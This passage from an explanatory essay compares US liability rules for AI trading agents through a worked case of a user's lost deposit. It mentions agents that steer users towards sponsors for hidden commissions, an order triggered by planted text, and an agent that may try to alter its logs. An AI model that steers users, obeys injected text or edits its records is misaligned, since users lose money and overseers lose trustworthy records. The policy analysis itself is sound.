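|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a better product or favours a position on the page | Yes, by rearranging test pages | Yes, with the same test | A shop could test agents on its own pages | Rarely |
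| Favours a sponsor | Can test how readily the model does so | Yes, and it knows who pays | Only by comparing many orders with the payments | Rarely |
| Gives too little weight to means or a deadline | Yes, by changing one fact at a time | Yes, with the same test | No | Only by repeating the request with different facts |
| Changes its advice sharply after a small change in an answer | Yes | Yes | No | Only by asking again |
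| Trades too much | Yes, in simulated trading | Yes, in simulated trading | Yes, from the first orders | Yes, from the activity log |

The deployer could have tested for every failure in the table. The developer could have run most of the same tests, but it may not know what instructions the deployer will add or which products the agent will be able to buy. A platform that offers its own agent could run all the deployer's tests.

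Users could find some of these problems by repeating their requests with small changes. But Maya would then have to test an agent she uses because she didn't want to do the work herself. A spending limit would reduce her loss, but she still wouldn't know which failure to expect.

An update can change an agent's behaviour, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the deployer would have to repeat its tests after each update. It can only do that if the developer announces the update or lets the deployer keep using the old version.

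These tests don't have to be expensive. Bakshi and colleagues published their code and all 77,014 of the models' replies so that companies and regulators could run the same checks. A deployer that sells investment advice without running them would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

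## Ways to divide responsibility, compared on the same cases

Deployers can find many of an agent's failures by testing, but a patchwork of existing laws determines whether they must pay for the ones they miss. Reformers want clearer rules but disagree about who should pay, who should pay first, and whether the user should have to prove that somebody was careless.

The comparison below applies each proposal to Maya's account as if it were already law. It assumes that she can recover damages for a purely financial loss, although courts often refuse them in negligence cases.

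### The size of the claim

The simplest measure of Maya's loss is the $8,000 fall in her account. A court could instead compare the $12,000 she has left with what a suitable investment would have been worth. If that investment were cash earning 4 per cent a year, her $20,000 would have earned about $533 over eight months, so her claim would be about $8,533.

The deployer could object that someone who asked for growth at moderate risk did not want to hold only cash. Suppose a suitable portfolio was $15,000 in cash, which would have earned $400, and $5,000 in a broad stock fund. If the fund had fallen by 10 per cent, Maya would have had $19,900 and her claim would be $7,900. If it had risen by 10 per cent, her claim would be $8,900. The choice of comparison portfolio therefore matters less here than who pays.

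Maya's own fault could reduce the claim much more. She put two conflicting goals in one message, and she could have kept the deposit in another account. Most US states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If a court put 20 per cent of the fault on Maya, she would receive $6,827 of the $8,533. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still use, any fault of hers would leave her with nothing. Some states deny compensation only when the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 50 per cent, Maya would receive $4,352 at 49 per cent fault and nothing at 50 per cent.

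Jurors may give victims a larger share of the fault when software is involved. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault.

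In the first round, 36 per cent of participants put some of the fault on the AI. In the second, some of that fault moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the relevant responses, depending on how the researchers counted. Maya is both the victim and the user. Suppose a juror first gives the deployer 60 per cent of the fault, and the agent and Maya 20 per cent each. If the juror then splits the agent's share equally between the deployer and Maya, Maya's share rises to 30 per cent and costs her another $853.

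Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant who was at fault. Suppose Maya is 20 per cent at fault, the deployer 50 per cent and the developer 30 per cent, and the deployer is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, she would collect $2,560 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe her the full $6,827 and could try to recover the deployer's part. Jurors could still assign some of the blame to Maya, but she could collect whatever they awarded her.

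### Leaving the loss with a user who was warned

The brokers' terms from 2026 already make the user bear the loss after a general warning. This approach keeps agents cheap and lets people follow unusual strategies without first persuading a company to insure them. Users' knowledge also gives it some support. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand most fully how they will use an AI system, and so what could happen if it fails.

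The same work adds that users may not know about limitations that companies earlier in the supply chain have already found. For example, if a company has found that the agent often gives too little weight to deadlines, users will not learn this from a general warning.

The agent's design can also stop a user from acting on a warning. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, argues that a developer cannot blame a user for failing to intervene if the developer's design hid what the agent was doing. By that reasoning, a court should not fault Maya for not stopping an order she had never seen, though it could still fault her if she ignored a clear alert about that order.

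A stricter version of the rule would make the user bear the loss only after a specific warning, such as "this order could leave you without your deposit". That would be much fairer, but software that can give such a warning can also wait for the user's answer before it buys.

### A duty of loyalty on developers and deployers

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make developers and deployers owe consumers a duty of loyalty, starting with regulated sectors such as finance and health care. The companies would have to:

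- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- make sure the agent does not steer users towards the companies' own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
- obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

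They think this needs legislation because courts are unlikely to find such a duty in existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly. They would model it on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US law on workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A company that offers a general assistant would owe Maya loyalty when the assistant traded for her, but not when it suggested a recipe.

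ERISA may also offer a way to hold developers responsible. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that a company with discretion over a plan's assets can be a fiduciary under ERISA even if it has no contract with the people in the plan. By analogy, the developer of an agent that decides how to invest could owe duties to users it has never dealt with. The developer could reply that it supplied a model and that the deployer gave the model its discretion.

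*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) bases the duty on how the agents are designed. It argues that because companies build conversational agents that seem attentive and competent, and people treat them as advisers, the companies should accept an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by noting that a hammer does not give personal guidance on many areas of a user's life. The duty would fall on the companies in any case.

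Another objection is that a loyal agent might overrule its user. Erickson answers that it could usually warn the user without refusing the request. If someone with money to spare wanted to put all of it into one sector, a loyal agent could explain the danger and then buy the shares.

Senator Mark Warner has put these ideas into a bill. In June 2026 he called for a duty of loyalty that would make AI agents put their users first, particularly in financial services (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He published a draft of the AI AGENT Act later that month and introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July.

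The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would require more than loyalty. It would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. These requirements would cover the honest misreading in version A as well as the hidden commission in version B.

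Maya might still get nothing from the draft bill. It covers agents that people use on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Robinhood had 27.7 million in July, so an agent that traded only there would probably not be covered. The FTC would enforce the bill's duties and could count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill leaves open how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority.

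The finance professor Andrew Lo gives a reason to close that gap. In PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI’s Ability to Offer Financial Advice*, he says that putting a client's interests first "has no teeth" without legal liability.

### Objections to new fiduciaries

The main critique of such duties is older than AI agents. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) feared that this would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' market power.

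In *Symposium*, their summary of the critique, Khan and Pozen also argue that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. A company that earns its money from advertisers would have little economic reason to put users first. They add that a fiduciary's client normally understands the basic terms of the relationship, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know the company classified their interests.

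In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that the two duties fall on different parties, with the company owing loyalty to its users and its directors owing loyalty to the shareholders. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already work this way when they act as investment advisers. Directors would have to respect the company's duties to its users because Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, does not let them break the law to increase profits.

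Tuch's reply is persuasive for trading agents, because investment firms have long had both shareholders and fiduciary duties to clients. Khan and Pozen also contrasted Facebook, which gives people access to a network, with doctors and lawyers, who make individual judgments for their clients. An agent that chooses Maya's investments is closer to a doctor or lawyer. Khan and Pozen's point about market power still holds, since a duty of loyalty would not give her more agents to choose from. Warner's bill is meant to address this separately by requiring large platforms to accept agents from other companies.

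Davis Wright Tremaine expects loyalty duties to push companies from advertising towards subscriptions or flat fees, and the same argument applies to agents. Suppose an agent is free because the deployer earns $60 a year in commissions by steering each user into products that cost $90 a year more. If the company stops steering and openly charges $60 instead, the user saves $30. Someone who can't afford the $60 loses access to the agent, though that person was already paying the extra $90 without knowing it.

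Disloyalty would be difficult to prove. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that an agent's honest but mistaken guess about what a user wants may be hard to tell apart from favouritism. Maya has this difficulty with versions A and B. Goodman adds that AI systems cannot yet reliably explain their own decisions. She also doubts the FTC's independence now that the Supreme Court has upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of such agencies.

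Some firms might respond to these concerns by putting a licensed professional in charge. ZwillGen imagines one adviser nominally supervising 10,000 accounts. An adviser who did nothing else for 2,000 hours a year could spend 12 minutes on each account, which is too little to judge the agent's trades.

### Making the platform pay first

Under this rule, Maya's broker would refund her and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. European banks already do this when a payment company causes an unauthorised transfer. Maya would not need to work out whether the developer or the deployer caused the error, and she would be dealing with a regulated company that could probably pay.

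*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) suggests a broader version based on chain-of-distribution liability. Under this US doctrine, someone harmed by a defective product can claim from any business in the chain that sold it, including the manufacturer, the distributor and the shop. Applied to agents, it would let Maya claim from the developer, the deployer or perhaps the broker.

The broker, which never saw her message, might respond by refusing all outside agents. In the model in *Delegation Rights*, if a platform can shut out agents whenever it likes, users and agent companies invest less in them because they could lose that investment. The paper proposes requiring platforms to admit agents that an independent body has certified, while letting them refuse the rest. It also warns that overly strict standards would keep new companies out.

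Warner's draft would similarly limit large platforms' freedom to refuse registered agents. If Congress also made platforms pay first, a platform would have to pay for mistakes made by software it was not allowed to reject. That would be reasonable only if the agent's company had to carry insurance or post a bond, a requirement *Delegation Rights* suggests for high-risk agents.

### Strict liability for the deployer

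*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that if an operator's liability depends on how much control it exercises over an agent, the operator can avoid liability by leaving the agent alone. Strict liability removes this incentive to give up control, because the operator pays for harm no matter how little it supervised the agent.

The law would still have to separate the agent's errors from ordinary market losses. One way is to cover only orders that conflict with the user's recorded instructions. The order in Maya's case would qualify because it put her deposit at risk.

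That rule would miss many cases of steering, so strict liability cannot replace a duty of loyalty. ZwillGen observes that a product can be safe and work as its maker intended while working against the user. If Maya's agent had chosen a suitable fund that cost $90 a year more because it paid a commission, the order would not have broken any of her instructions.

Deployers would also charge more or restrict their agents, and small companies might leave the market because a single fault could bankrupt them. Erickson argues that the AI industry has ample resources to meet higher standards. That is true of the largest developers, but not of every company that builds an app on their models.

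### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Insurance addresses the risk that the responsible company cannot pay. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover and insurers could charge more for agents with greater autonomy. Companies would then have a financial incentive to design safer agents.

In the earlier worked example, two precautions that cost $7 a year cut the expected loss on each account from $80 to $16. If an insurer adds half the expected loss for its costs and profit, the premium falls from $120 to $24. The deployer would then have good reason to spend the $7, because it would save $96 in premiums. But the insurer would have to know how much the precautions reduced the expected loss.

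Insurers do not have that information yet. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) concludes that most legal and policy proposals assume an estimate of losses is already available, and tries to build one from records of agents' behaviour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The report still forecasts that cover worth billions of dollars per company will be possible by 2030 if insurers work together.

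*Acting with AI* distinguishes who pays from who is responsible and why. Insurance determines only who pays, so liability rules would still be needed to determine which claims the insurer must pay.

Voluntary schemes may pay much less than the user lost. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that users now depend on people to decide their complaints, and that compensation under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies may not match the loss.

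A compensation fund would pay victims from a levy on companies. It could cover people whose deployer had disappeared or carried no insurance, but a flat levy would do little for safety. Suppose two deployers have the same number of customers, and expected losses are $16 per account at one and $80 at the other. A flat levy that covered both would be $48 per account. The careful company would pay three times its expected losses, while the careless one would pay $32 less than its own and have little reason to improve.

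A more radical idea is to hold the agent itself responsible. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents hold their own funds on a blockchain and offer their reputation as collateral, which they would lose if they defaulted. Losing that reputation might warn later customers, but it would not compensate Maya.

### The three versions under each rule

The table assumes that an outside company deployed the agent and that users can claim compensation for a breach of each duty. Even when a company pays, Maya's own fault might reduce the amount.

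| Rule | A: honest misreading | B: hidden commission | C: planted text | Precaution it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays after a fair warning | Maya | Deployer, because it hid the commission | Maya | Users risk less money |
| Duty of loyalty, with consent for large orders | Deployer, if it should have asked first | Deployer | Deployer, if it should have asked first | Deployers stop steering and ask before large orders |
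| Duty of loyalty and care | Deployer, if careless | Deployer | Deployer, if its security was careless | Deployers also test and protect their agents |
| Platform pays first | Broker, which recovers from the deployer if it can | Broker, then deployer | Broker, then anyone at fault | Brokers vet agents and limit orders |
| Strict liability for breaking instructions | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployers test, protect and restrict their agents |
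| Compulsory insurance | Deployer's insurer | Deployer, if the policy excludes deliberate wrongdoing | Deployer's insurer | Whatever the insurer can check and reward |
| Compensation fund | Fund | Fund, then deployer | Fund | Very little, if the levy is flat |

The rules agree most in version B, where the deployer caused the harm and profited from it. But if the deployer had disclosed its commission in terms that Maya never opened, the first rule would make her bear the loss in this version too, while a strong duty of loyalty would not.

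The results also depend on who runs the agent. If the broker runs it, the broker is both deployer and platform. If Maya builds her own agent from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, she is the deployer as well as the user. Version B could then happen only if someone else had built in the preference, such as the maker of a stock-picking tool she added to the agent.

| Rule | Broker's own agent | Agent Maya built | Precaution it encourages |
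|---|---|---|---|
| User pays after a fair warning | Maya in A and C, broker in B | Maya in A and C, toolmaker in B | Maya limits the money at stake |
| Duty of loyalty, with consent for large orders | Broker in B, and in A and C if it should have asked first | Maya in A and C, toolmaker in B if the duty covers it | The broker asks first, and Maya chooses her tools carefully |
| Duty of loyalty and care | Broker in B, and in A and C if careless | Maya in A and C, toolmaker in B if the duty covers it | The broker tests its agent, and Maya tests hers |
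| Platform pays first | Broker in all three | Broker in all three, but it could reclaim the money from Maya if she was at fault | The broker may block home-made agents |
| Strict liability for breaking instructions | Broker in all three | Maya in all three, with a claim against the toolmaker in B | The broker restricts its agent, and Maya restricts hers |
| Compulsory insurance | Broker's insurer in A and C, broker in B if the policy excludes it | Maya's insurer in A and C if she has cover, toolmaker or its insurer in B | Insurers check both agents |
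| Compensation fund | Fund in all three, then broker in B | Fund, if it accepts people who paid no levy | Very little |

Most of the rules make the broker responsible for its own agent. For the home-made agent, the main alternative to holding Maya responsible is holding the model's developer responsible. The developer cannot see how she uses the model, and cannot withdraw or repair the copy on her computer. If it had to pay for her mistakes, it would probably stop releasing models for download. Warner's draft treats a user who runs a personal agent as the agent's provider, so Maya would have to register with the FTC and would owe a provider's legal duties to herself.

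### Dividing responsibility by control

Dividing responsibility by control can combine parts of these proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Noam Kolt to allocate liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to put things right afterwards. A deployer would not reduce its liability by leaving its agent unsupervised, because it would still have had the ability to prevent the harm.

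On this basis, the deployer should be the first to answer to Maya, because it received her message, chose the agent's tools and decided when the agent had to ask. If an order breaks a limit she stated, such as an amount she needs by a certain date, the deployer should pay without her having to prove carelessness, since a court can check the records to see whether the limit was broken. For choices within her limits, such as which of two similar funds to buy, she should have to prove carelessness. Otherwise, any disappointing investment could lead to a claim.

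This rule makes the deployer pay in version A. A reasonable opponent would apply strict liability only to limits that users enter as numbers, because a sentence like Maya's needs interpretation. Companies could then predict their costs better. But a deployer that never offered users a form for entering their limits would escape strict liability.

In version B, the deployer should compensate Maya and give up the commission, even if the investment makes money. Otherwise it could profit from steering whenever the market rose. Opponents who value choice would allow a commission that the user clearly accepted in return for a lower price.

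Version C is harder because a criminal caused the loss. The deployer decided what the agent could read and what it could do afterwards, so the deployer should pay unless it can show it took the precautions a careful company would take. Compulsory insurance could cover attacks that get past those precautions. An opponent of this rule would require Maya to prove that the deployer was careless, since courts do not usually presume that a business is to blame for someone else's crime.

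The developer should be responsible for what it alone can test or change. That includes weaknesses it knew about but did not report to the deployer, and unannounced updates that changed the model's behaviour. The deployer would normally pay Maya and then recover the developer's share from it. If the deployer could not pay, Maya should be able to claim from a developer whose fault contributed to the loss.

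Nguyen and colleagues would let developers and deployers divide responsibility mainly by contract, because both are likely to be companies that can negotiate. That works between two large companies, but a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers. The law should therefore not let developers make deployers pay for faults that only the developer could have found.

The platform should be responsible for its own part in the transaction. It should check who runs an agent before connecting it, enforce any limits Maya has set with it, and act promptly when she cancels the agent's access. It should not have to pay when another company misreads a message that the platform never received. Supporters of making the platform pay could reply that Maya would then have to seek payment from a deployer that may be abroad or insolvent. A compromise would make the platform pay first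 only if it had connected an agent whose deployer had no insurance.

The user should be responsible for the amount she puts at risk, the truth of what she tells the agent, market losses within the limits she set, and knowingly overriding any required warnings. Failing to watch every trade should not count against her, because people use agents to avoid that work.

Brokers would instead expect users to monitor their accounts. Their argument is stronger when the user has received a specific alert. Suppose Maya received one when her account had fallen to $18,400, and she did nothing even though she had time to sell. She lost $1,600 before the alert and $6,400 after it. If a court found her 20 per cent at fault for the later loss only, it would reduce her $8,533 claim by $1,280, to $7,253.

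### Duties that a contract should not remove

Users and companies should remain free to agree on some terms. Users can reasonably choose how much risk to take, which investments an agent may buy and how often it must check with them. A company can also offer a narrow service, such as an agent that manages only $5,000.

Retail users should not be able to sign away the deployer's duties to follow their stated limits, use reasonable care and security, avoid harmful steering, and stop when they cancel. These duties matter most to people who do not read the terms, so a clause in those terms should not remove them. Under Warner's draft, no contract or form of consent could waive the agent's duties, and courts would ignore inconsistent terms when deciding what the user could reasonably expect.

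An opponent could accept the ban for beginners but let experienced investors waive some protection in return for a lower price. Securities law already treats wealthy and professional investors differently in some areas. The exception would need a real test of experience, because people would soon tick a box marked "I am an experienced investor" without reading it.

The duty to keep records should not be waivable either. The deployer should keep the user's messages, the material the agent read, the options it compared, the model version, and any payments linked to those options. The platform should keep the orders, the warnings it sent, and proof of who had access. The developer should keep a history of changes to the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that records should identify who set the agent's scope and who approved each action the agent referred to a person.

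The agent should not be able to edit these records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* warns that a misbehaving agent may try to alter them. If a company loses records it had to keep, a court should presume they would have supported the user's account, unless the company can show otherwise. Without that presumption, a deployer accused of steering could be better off with no logs.

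Warner's draft would require real-time records of an agent's actions and give users access to them, but it exempts records that a user has told the agent to delete. Maya might clear her history for privacy and later find that she had destroyed her evidence. Privacy advocates would defend her right to delete it, since detailed logs of people's finances are dangerous if they leak. The deployer could instead keep a locked copy that only Maya, a court or a regulator could open, and delete it after the deadline for bringing a claim.
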